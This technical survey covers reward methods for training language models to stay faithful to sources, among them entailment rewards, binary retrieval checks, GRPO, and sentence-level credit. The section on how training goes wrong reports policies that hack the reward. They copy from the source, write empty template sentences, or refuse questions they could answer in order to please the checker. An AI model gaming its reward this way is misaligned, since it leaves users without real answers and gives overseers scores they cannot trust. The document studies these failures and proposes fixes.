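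Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose a preference model scores a supported answer 0.1 points above an unsupported one, and a concise answer 3 points above a padded one. It could get every pair right on a benchmark where each pair differs in only one of these ways. But it would score a concise unsupported answer 2.9 points above a padded supported one, and a policy trained against it would learn to put brevity ahead of faithfulness to the source.

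## Rewards that check support without ranking answers

A support reward scores one answer at a time, and the score can measure something without reference to other answers, such as the share of claims that the evidence supports. But training still tends to compare answers, because the usual algorithm measures each answer's score against those of other answers to the same prompt.

### The entailment reward

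IBM's team turned entailment labels into preference pairs. A year earlier, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) had used an entailment classifier's output directly as the reward for writing summaries. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes an earlier summariser, from 2018, that learned from an entailment score.

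Roit's classifier is an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. It reads the article and the summary, then outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if it doesn't. The reward is the logarithm of the probability $p$ that it gives to "1". A summary that the classifier is 99% sure about gets −0.01, one at 50% gets −0.69, and one at 1% gets −4.61. A KL term keeps the policy close to an ordinary supervised summariser, and a weight $\alpha$ balances the two:

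$$(1-\alpha)\log p \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Because the reward is a logarithm, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each summary by $p^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, before rescaling. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the exponent is 9. If the reference model is equally likely to generate a summary with $p = 0.99$ and one with $p = 0.5$, the optimal policy generates the first about 470 times as often. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the exponent is 4 and the ratio is about 15.

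The team worked mainly with XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the opening sentence is used as the summary of the rest. Only about a fifth of these summaries are entailed by their articles, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Raters judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary.

| Summaries | Supported, according to raters | Supported, according to the classifier |
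|---|---|---|
| Original XSum summaries | 23.6% | Not reported |
| Supervised training | 27.3% | 63.9% |
| Supervised training on entailed summaries only | 31.3% | 74.5% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 83.2% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 94.7% |

The classifier was much more useful as a reward than as a filter for training data. Raters found that the summaries in the bottom row covered the important points more often than those of the supervised model (78.0% compared with 61.6%), so the policy had not become faithful by leaving out important points.

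The two columns are far apart, however. Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that most raters had rejected and found small additions, such as a name, a number or a job title, in 28. One summary supplied the job of a man whose job the article didn't give. The classifier had passed most of these summaries, and training can't correct errors that the classifier doesn't detect.

The team also compared their policy with an earlier model trained by RLHF on human comparisons. On Reddit posts, 99.4% of their policy's summaries passed the classifier, against 94.6% of the RLHF model's. This test favours their policy, which was trained against the same classifier. Its lead was smaller, at 77.6 to 74.2, on a separate metric based on whether questions about the summary get the same answers from the post. The RLHF summaries were also longer, at 37 tokens against 27, which gave them more room for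 error. Human raters did not compare the two sets of summaries.

### Scoring claim by claim

A single verdict is enough for a one-sentence summary, but a long answer can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. VeriScore, an automatic measure of factuality, extracts the checkable claims from an answer, searches the web for evidence on each, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) made VeriScore fast enough to use as a reward by running the extractions, searches and checks in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

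If an answer has $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the original model's}]$$

An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 gets $15/21 = 0.71$ from the first term. Without the five unsupported claims, it would get $15/16 = 0.94$. An answer with a single supported claim gets only 0.5 because of the 1 in the denominator, so a policy can still raise its reward by adding claims that are very likely to be supported. The second term rewards detail, although the main version of the method sets $\lambda$ to zero.

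For the last term, with $\mu = 0.1$, a language model judge compares the new answer with the untrained model's answer and picks the better one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added this term because true claims can be irrelevant, which a factuality check alone would miss. The most developed version of claim-by-claim reward therefore relies on comparison for relevance and on an absolute check only for factuality.

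Roit's policy, trained with the entailment reward, reads the article it has to summarise, whereas a policy trained with the VeriScore reward answers from memory and only the checker reads the web pages. The VeriScore policy can learn to leave out the kinds of claims it usually gets wrong, but it gets no practice in reading a source. Its reward measures factuality, as far as the search results can establish it, but does not measure faithfulness to a document that a user supplies.

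### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, simplified the check to a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. The policy again answers from memory. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 selects prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, whose recorded answers contain checkable facts.
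2. A web search based on each recorded answer finds up to ten pages, which the researchers store. They drop any prompt with fewer than three pages.
3. During training, the policy writes an answer, and a keyword search picks the eight passages from the stored pages that match it best.
4. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the passages and the complete answer in one pass and looks for contradictions.
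5. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

The system stores the pages in advance, so it doesn't have to search the web for each new answer. Because it reads each answer once instead of claim by claim, it processed two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

The reward penalises claims that the passages contradict, but not claims that they merely fail to support. Suppose a museum's web page gives a closing time of five o'clock and doesn't mention a café. "The museum closes at six" gets 0, and "I don't know" gets 1. "The museum closes at five and has a rooftop café" also gets 1, even if the policy invented the café, because the checker's instructions explicitly allow information that the passages neither support nor contradict. VeriScore would count the café as an unsupported claim.

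This leniency protects true claims that the search failed to confirm, but it also lets a fabricated claim pass whenever the stored pages don't cover it. Such gaps are probably most common on obscure subjects, where language models are also least reliable.

A single contradiction loses an answer the whole reward, which creates strong pressure to drop doubtful claims. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of passing, the whole answer passes only 36% of the time. Removing a claim with a 50% chance of passing doubles the answer's chance, whereas removing one with a 99% chance raises it by about 1%. VeriScore creates less pressure, since an answer with 19 of 20 claims supported gets 0.90, and correcting the last one raises this to 0.95.

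All passing answers get the same reward, so the reward does not favour one over another. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before normalisation. If one passing answer is twice as likely as another under the reference model, it remains twice as likely under the optimal policy. A graded reward would also change the relative probabilities of acceptable answers, and therefore the style and level of detail of the policy's output.

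Chen, Asai and colleagues tested whether simpler changes to existing rewards would work as well. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 still made the answers worse. When they scored claims only for contradiction, the policy learned to write true but less relevant statements. When they had the same checker rate answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles. They attribute the benefit to combining a verdict on the whole answer with a two-valued reward.

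### How GRPO brings comparison back

Both teams trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO normally trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. The policy writes a group of $n$ answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is

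$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

The binary-reward experiments used groups of eight answers. If two answers in a group pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each of the other six gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Training then raises the probability of each token in the passing answers and lowers it in the others, with the same kind of clipping as in PPO.

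The numerator can be rewritten as an average of pairwise differences:

$$r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_i - r_j)$$

A passing answer in this group scores 1 more than six others and ties with the rest, which gives $6/8 = 0.75$. The checker judged each answer alone, but the update depends on how the answer's score compares with the others in the group. The table shows how much the value of the same verdict can vary.

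| Answers that pass, out of eight | Advantage of a passing answer | Advantage of a failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that is the only one in its group to pass gets seven times the advantage of one that passes along with six others. Adding a constant to every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages, just as adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model.

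The absolute verdict still matters when all the answers are bad. If all eight contain a contradiction, the binary reward contributes nothing to the update. A ranking of the same answers would still have a winner, and DPO would train the policy towards that answer, including its errors. A graded reward behaves like a ranking here, because an answer with 40% of its claims supported gets a positive advantage when the others have 30%.

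Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. If half the answers in a group score 0.80 and half score 0.82, their advantages are −1 and +1, as if the scores had been 0 and 1. With a graded checker, a gap of 0.02 may be just noise. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing, so the same answers would get advantages of −0.01 and +0.01.

### The comparison on Qwen3-8B

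Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, in several ways and measured its hallucination rate, the share of claims in its answers that retrieved evidence did not support. They tested it on writing biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them rare, taken from real conversations.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval win rate |
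|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 55.7% |
| DPO on factuality-ranked pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% is for biographies alone, although the paper's introduction presents it as the result for long answers in general. Across both tests, the rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The binary reward's lead over VeriScore also comes almost entirely from the biographies, since the two were 0.3 points apart on WildHallucinations.

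The evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, but the training reward did not penalise them, so training against contradictions must have removed many unsupported claims as well. In the biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

On AlpacaEval, the binary reward lowered the win rate by 0.8 points and VeriScore lowered it by 12.5 points, which the introduction reports as relative drops of 1.4% and 22.8%. This is the clearest advantage of the binary reward in the experiment, but the VeriScore baseline may have been weak. The paper's description of it does not mention the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent this kind of damage. In their own experiments, the policy won 54.4% of comparisons with the original model when trained with that term and 43.5% when trained without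 it. Dividing by the standard deviation may also have hurt a graded reward more than a binary one.

Accepting "I don't know" as a response reduced wrong answers to short questions. On PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects, the share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, mostly because the trained model declined 55.2% of the questions. It answered about 18% correctly, slightly fewer than the 20% before training. When it had to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before, so it had learned when to decline without losing knowledge.

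Training with the general quality judge serves as a control. It used the same algorithm and fresh answers, but the judge rated overall quality without retrieved evidence, and hallucination became slightly worse. GRPO alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, which also requires a reward that depends on the evidence.

### Ranking answers by the same evidence

The DPO and binary-reward runs differ in more than ranking, so the gap between them may not be due to ranking alone. For DPO, the untrained model wrote eight answers per prompt and VeriScore graded them. The researchers then paired the two answers that differed most in factuality among those within 10% of each other in length. These pairs stayed fixed, whereas the GRPO runs graded new answers from the current policy throughout training, so their feedback reflected the policy's mistakes as they changed. DPO also learned from a different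 checker. The researchers decided against building pairs from the binary reward because many prompts would have given answers with identical scores, which can't form a preference pair.

Comparing DPO with the VeriScore reward holds the checker constant. The gap in average hallucination is still large, at 53.4% for DPO and 40.6% for the VeriScore reward, but the two methods also differ in their loss and in whether the policy writes new answers during training. A clean test would have the policy write new answers throughout, grade them with one checker, and train one copy with DPO on the resulting pairs and another with GRPO on the scores.

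Developers ranked answers by factuality before they used factuality as an online reward. In 2023, Tian and colleagues scored a model's answers with automatic factuality measures and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, using prompts from particular domains. FLAME, published by Lin and colleagues in 2024, extended this to more varied instructions. Later research has found it important to use answers the model wrote itself, because training on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more. In 2025, Peng and colleagues combined a preference model's scores for general quality with factuality checks from verification programs, then used the combined scores to form pairs for training with DPO's ranking loss.

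Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compare the two uses more closely. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, then continued with either DPO or GRPO. For DPO, they sampled ten answers per prompt and, again keeping lengths similar, chose the pair with the largest gap in the share of supported claims. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging wins against the original model.

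| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO on factuality-ranked pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Here DPO did almost as well as GRPO on factuality. GRPO had a much higher win rate, mostly because its reward also measured relevance. With factuality alone, GRPO led DPO by 5.7 points, and adding the relevance term widened the lead by another 10.9. DPO was not tested with pairs chosen for both relevance and factuality. These results suggest that a ranking loss can use a checker's verdicts well, and that optimising for factuality alone makes answers worse under either kind of training. All of the results come from automatic judges, because checking long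 answers by hand was too expensive.

A later replication found smaller benefits from both rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with each reward as baselines for their own method. Their measure combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, capped at an expected number.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
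|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

These scores are not comparable with hallucination rates because they also penalise an answer for making too few supported claims. If 20 supported claims are expected, an answer with 20 claims, 12 of them supported, scores 0.60. If the policy cuts it to nine claims, eight of them supported, the hallucination rate falls from 40% to 11%, but the score drops to 0.55. The lack of improvement on Qwen3-8B therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show that the value of these rewards depends on the model and on how much detail a user wants. The two rewards were never more than 0.7 points apart, so there is little reason to think that the binary form is better in general.

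Luo and colleagues got higher scores by using the checker to prepare fine-tuning data rather than as a reward or a ranking. They used VeriScore to grade each step of a model's reasoning, marked the steps as reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps. They then fine-tuned the model to produce both the marked reasoning and the rewritten answer. This raised Qwen3-8B to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B to 71.8. The final evaluation also used GPT-5, which may have favoured their method.

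### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that the source doesn't support. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examines this using questions paired with passages. Some questions require combining facts from several passages, and others require logical deduction from one. Each reasoning step is labelled faithful if the passages support it or if it follows from them. Among the human-labelled examples with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% reached the right answer. In one of these, the passages left out a fact about a Swedish football club, and the model supplied it correctly from memory.

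Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce such shortcuts. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, first with a task reward that measures how closely the answer matches the known one. They then added a support reward equal to the share of steps that a 4-billion-parameter checker, fine-tuned on their data, labels as faithful. Unlike the checkers that search the web, this one judges the policy against passages that the policy has also read, so it rewards faithfulness directly. The table gives the average share of steps that Qwen3.5-27B judged faithful.

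| Policy size | Before training | Task reward only | Task and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| 4 billion | 77.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| 8 billion | 78.3% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

The task reward alone raised the smallest model's answer score from 17.7 to 39.1 on questions that need several passages, but it also made the model's reasoning less faithful. Adding the step reward reversed the loss of faithfulness and raised the answer score to 40.1. The task reward did not make the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning less faithful.

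Qwen3.5-27B had also helped label the data that trained the checker, so the policy may have learned some of Qwen's own judgements. Using a Gemma model as the judge gave similar results, with the smallest policy rising from 68.2% to 74.1%, but a Gemma model had helped with the labels too. The two larger policies improved by only 1 to 2 points under either judge. When tested against human labels, the judges had F1 scores of only about 75 and 77 out of 100 for finding unfaithful steps, so gains that small are uncertain, while the smallest policy's larger gain is easier to trust.

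## How training for faithfulness goes wrong

A support reward measures how much of an answer a checker accepts. A policy can raise it without getting better at using its source, by copying the source, writing sentences with too little content to be wrong, or declining to answer. Even a policy that learns to be faithful will repeat its source's mistakes. Training also favours answers that the checker accepts by mistake.

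### Why copying pays

A copied sentence nearly always passes a checker, because the source contains the same words. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, using ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, each with five retrieved passages. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words lay in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as self-written otherwise. Their checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Human labels on another dataset, RAGTruth, showed errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, which confirms that copying does avoid unsupported claims.

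Suppose a model copies a share $k$ of an answer's sentences and writes the rest itself. The checker passes a share $v$ of the copied sentences and a share $u$ of the self-written ones. The reward $R$ is the share of all the sentences that pass, so

$$R = (1-k)\,u + k\,v = u + k\,(v-u)$$

The reward therefore equals the support rate of the self-written sentences plus the copied share times the gap between the two rates. If 80% of self-written sentences and 95% of copied ones pass, an answer that copies 40% of its sentences scores 86.0 out of 100 on average. One that copies 70% scores 90.5, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. To gain the same 4.5 points without copying more, the model would have to raise the support rate of its own sentences from 80% to 87.5%.

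Copying suits users who want exact quotation, but a copied sentence may not answer the question. Rewarding copying also gives the model little practice at combining and rephrasing what it has read, which is where most of its errors occur. Policies trained with a grounded preference model may learn to copy too, since the answers from IBM's entailment-only policy closely resembled their source documents.

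### What policies learn from the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise this reward in several ways. The table gives the share of supported self-written sentences that are empty, meaning that the checker accepts them when it reads only the question. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of ASQA's known short answers that appear in the model's response.

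| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5% | 74 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6% | 14 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8% | 60 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2% | 37 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8% | 56 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
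| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8% | 60 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Plain GRPO reached a reward of 98.9, close to the maximum, while its answers got much worse. By the end of training, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying explains only part of the reward, because an answer copied entirely from the passages would average 95.8 at the untrained model's rates. The rest probably came from writing less, since a 14-word answer can consist of the one sentence most likely to pass.

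The same training led Llama-3.1-8B to a different shortcut. It stopped copying and produced template sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released". These earned a reward of 99.8, but exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

The KL penalty, the standard defence against reward hacking, held Qwen's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Pham and colleagues argue that a different penalty strength would not help. They used $\beta = 0.04$, at which the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an answer with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 0.8 by $e^{0.2/0.04}$, or about 148. At $\beta = 0.4$ the factor is only 1.6, but the policy still favours whichever answer the checker prefers, for whatever reason. A stronger penalty would therefore weaken both the shortcut and the useful learning. They did not train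 with other strengths, so this argument is only theoretical.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copied share from the reward. The researchers set the multiple to the measured gap between the two support rates, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the policy wrote itself. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the policy declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions.

Refusing can be the right response. Under binary retrieval-augmented reward, a policy learned to decline short questions that it would mostly have got wrong. But the policy trained with the copy penalty often declined questions it could have answered. Across all the test sets, 47.2% of its refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part, according to a language model judge, compared with about 15% for the untrained models.

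The model trained with DPO also copied more, after training on pairs of the untrained model's answers ranked by the same reward. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the two answers in each pair were matched to copy almost equally. DPO led to less copying than plain GRPO, but this is weak evidence that ranking is the safer use of a checker, because DPO's fixed pairs and reference model limited how far the model could drift from its starting point and plain GRPO had no such limit. With the KL penalty, GRPO led to less copying than DPO.

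### Crediting what the model writes itself

GRPO makes copying harder to unlearn because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A copied sentence in a high-reward answer becomes more likely, and a well-supported sentence in a low-reward answer becomes less likely. Pham and colleagues counted how often this would happen in the untrained models' answers. Of the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, close to the 75.5% for grounded ones, which are self-written, informative and supported. The figure for empty sentences was 58.8%.

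Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it is copied from the passages.
2. The checker does not accept it when given only the question, so it adds some information.
3. The checker accepts it when given the passages.

A sentence that fails any test gets zero. If it passes them all, its credit depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

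$$r = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This gives 0.26 at $p = 0.6$, 0.85 at $p = 0.9$ and 1 at $p = 1$, so a sentence that barely passes scores much lower than one the checker passes with high confidence.

ASC then calculates advantages as GRPO does, but compares each sentence's credit with the credit of every sentence in the sampled answers to the same question. Suppose the policy writes two answers, each with two grounded sentences and a third that is copied in the first answer and unsupported in the second. The checker accepts everything in the first answer and two-thirds of the second, so GRPO gives every sentence in the first an advantage of +1 and every sentence in the second −1. This reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two grounded sentences in the second answer. If the checker accepts all four grounded sentences with full confidence, ASC gives each of them +0.71 and gives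 the copied and unsupported sentences −1.41 each.

The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different family than the checker, judged whether the passages supported each self-written sentence. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC cut the share of unsupported self-written sentences by a median of 38%. A second checker, also new to the policy, found 46% more supported self-written sentences per answer. The table gives averages over the five sets for two of the models. The sentence reward, a baseline, also compares sentences but tests them only for support.

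| Model and training | Self-written sentences unsupported | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
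| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

ASC's advantage is mainly in how much supported text the model still writes, since the baselines cut errors nearly as much, by 31% to 36% at the median. Pham and colleagues disqualified a result if copying, emptiness or refusals rose by more than 3 points, or if answers shrank by more than 15%. This ruled out 55 of the baselines' 60 results, and ASC had the lowest error rate among the remaining results in 18 of the 20 combinations. If the rule allowed rises of up to 10 points, ASC would lead in only 8. A comparison without a cut-off is more convincing. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no baseline had both a lower error rate than ASC and as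 many supported self-written sentences.

Removing parts of the method showed that each contributes. For Qwen3.5-9B, copying rose from 22.2% to 33.3% without the first test. Without the second test, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. When the researchers went back to one advantage per answer, the error rate rose on four of the five sets.

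Human annotators confirmed the main result, but only for one model and one set of questions. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, they checked one self-written sentence from each policy without knowing which policy had written it. They found 33.2% of the untrained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of ASC's, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's automatic checks had shown a 38% reduction for the same model and questions, so the automatic figures may somewhat overstate the improvement.

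The answers as a whole improved much less clearly. Two language model judges rated ASC's answers about the same as the untrained models', and their exact match scores stayed within one point of each other. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, with 41 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance. Still, neither judge rated any of the baselines above the untrained models.

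ASC also discourages correct refusals. A refusal usually earns no credit, and the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained ones had rightly declined. In 181 comparisons on such questions, ASC's answer won only 32.3% of the time. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with an objective that rewards correct refusals. The copy test also matches only exact words, so it counts a close paraphrase as self-written. The trained models did not exploit this, and wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 combinations, but larger models or models trained for longer might.

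### When the source is incomplete, inconsistent or wrong

A policy that writes its own well-supported sentences can still go wrong if the source is bad. *FaithEval*, a benchmark by Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), tests this with 4,900 questions whose sources a language model has altered or invented. In about half of them, the source no longer contains the answer. In 1,500, two documents support different answers. The remaining 1,000 are school science questions with an invented source that supports a false answer, for example that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The model is instructed to use only the information in the source and, for the first two kinds of question, to reply "unknown" or "conflict" where appropriate.

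| Model | Source lacks the answer | Documents conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Models that answered well from the original sources did not always refuse when an altered source lacked the answer. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly from the original sources, close to the best model's 80.1%, but almost never responded that an altered source lacked the answer. Asking models to explain their reasoning helped, although the best score on these questions was still only 71.8%. When Ming and colleagues told models to look out for conflicts, accuracy on ordinary, consistent sources fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

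GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no source. When given an invented source, it chose the answer the source supported 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. The researchers treat this as a failure of faithfulness, and it was at least a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt restricted the model to the source. But a model that ignores an invented passage about magnetic wood and says that wood is buoyant still gives the user a true answer.

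All 18 models in the study date from September 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The tasks still measure separate abilities that a single faithfulness score would combine. GPT-4o was very good at noticing when two documents disagreed but much worse at noticing when a document lacked the answer.

### Whether to follow a source that looks false

Benchmarks differ on what a model should do when its source contradicts what it has learned. On *FaithEval*'s science questions, the correct answer is the one a false source supports. *RAG-RewardBench* also includes planted documents with false information, but it scores the true answer as correct. No policy can do well on both unless something else in the prompt shows which behaviour the user wants.

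The first argument for following the source is that developers use retrieval to supply documents that are newer than the model's training data, private, or more reliable than its memory. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) adds an argument about training. When the source and the model's memory agree, a correct answer does not show which of them the model used, so only a conflict between them can show whether the model follows its source.

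They therefore built 99,094 conflicts from two question-answering datasets. A program finds the name, date or number that answers the question, replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, and makes the replacement the new correct answer. In a passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary now appears to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous. Each example also keeps the original answer, so a developer could turn it into a preference pair for standard DPO, with "Kiyomori" preferred to "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" for the same prompt.

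Ju and colleagues offer the data for training but did not train or test a model on it, so there is no evidence yet that it makes models more faithful. The data may also contain errors. An automatic audit of 200 examples found no faults, but it covered only one of the two source datasets and did not check whether the passages still made sense. One altered passage gives an actor's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois". In another published example, the new answer is Sri Lanka but the passage as printed still names the Maldives, and training on an example like that would teach a model to contradict its source.

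A model trained to accept odd passages, such as one that mentions "Amritsar, Illinois", also learns to follow a source even when the text itself gives reason for doubt. That habit may be useful with a company's own records, but it is dangerous with pages from the open web, where anyone can plant a false claim.

In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the opposite case, that training for faithfulness makes models rely too heavily on documents and neglect what they already know. In their example, a document states that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and a model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949, when he had written it in 1948. The example doesn't quite fit their argument, because the document gives the date of publication, not of writing, so a strict faithfulness check would have caught the mistake. The museum page with an out-of-date closing time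 is a clearer case, since the faithful answer there is wrong.

Much of this disagreement comes down to how reliable the source and the model are. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the source and the model's memory point to different ones. If the source is right 95% of the time, the memory is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the source is right in this case is

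$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} \approx 0.83$$

If the source is right only 70% of the time and the memory 90%, the chance falls to 21%. A reward that always favours the source would therefore improve accuracy in the first setting and reduce it in the second. The same model may be used in both settings on the same day, usually without any measurement of reliability in either.

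Accuracy matters, but so does letting users check an answer against its source, which they can't do when the answer comes from the model's memory. If the model silently replaces the source's claim with its own, the user may not know that the two conflict. A better response would give the source's answer and add that it may be out of date. However, a sentence-level support reward would penalise this warning because nothing in the source supports it, so a developer who wants such warnings has to reward them separately.

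### Separating faithful sentences from correct ones

Ma and colleagues built a reward model that judges both faithfulness and correctness. It first labels each sentence of an answer as faithful or unfaithful to the documents, then reasons about what that implies, and then labels the sentence as correct or incorrect. A sentence can therefore lose reward if it repeats a document's mistake, or earn reward if it is true but no document supports it.

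The training data came from a Chinese search engine run by Tencent and contained 8,648 answers with 93,322 sentences. One person marked whether the documents supported each sentence. A second person then checked whether the sentence was true, using web searches and reference works, and wrote a short reason. They judged about 13% of the sentences incorrect.

Finding those sentences proved difficult. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of incorrect sentences that the model flags with the share of flagged sentences that are actually incorrect. Labelling every sentence incorrect would score about 0.22 on the test data. A model trained only on whole answers scored 0.26, and one trained on each sentence's correctness scored 0.32. Adding the faithfulness labels and the reasoning raised this to 0.34, and reinforcement learning did not change it. If the two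 shares were equal, a score of 0.34 would mean that the model missed about two-thirds of the incorrect sentences and that about two-thirds of the sentences it flagged were correct.

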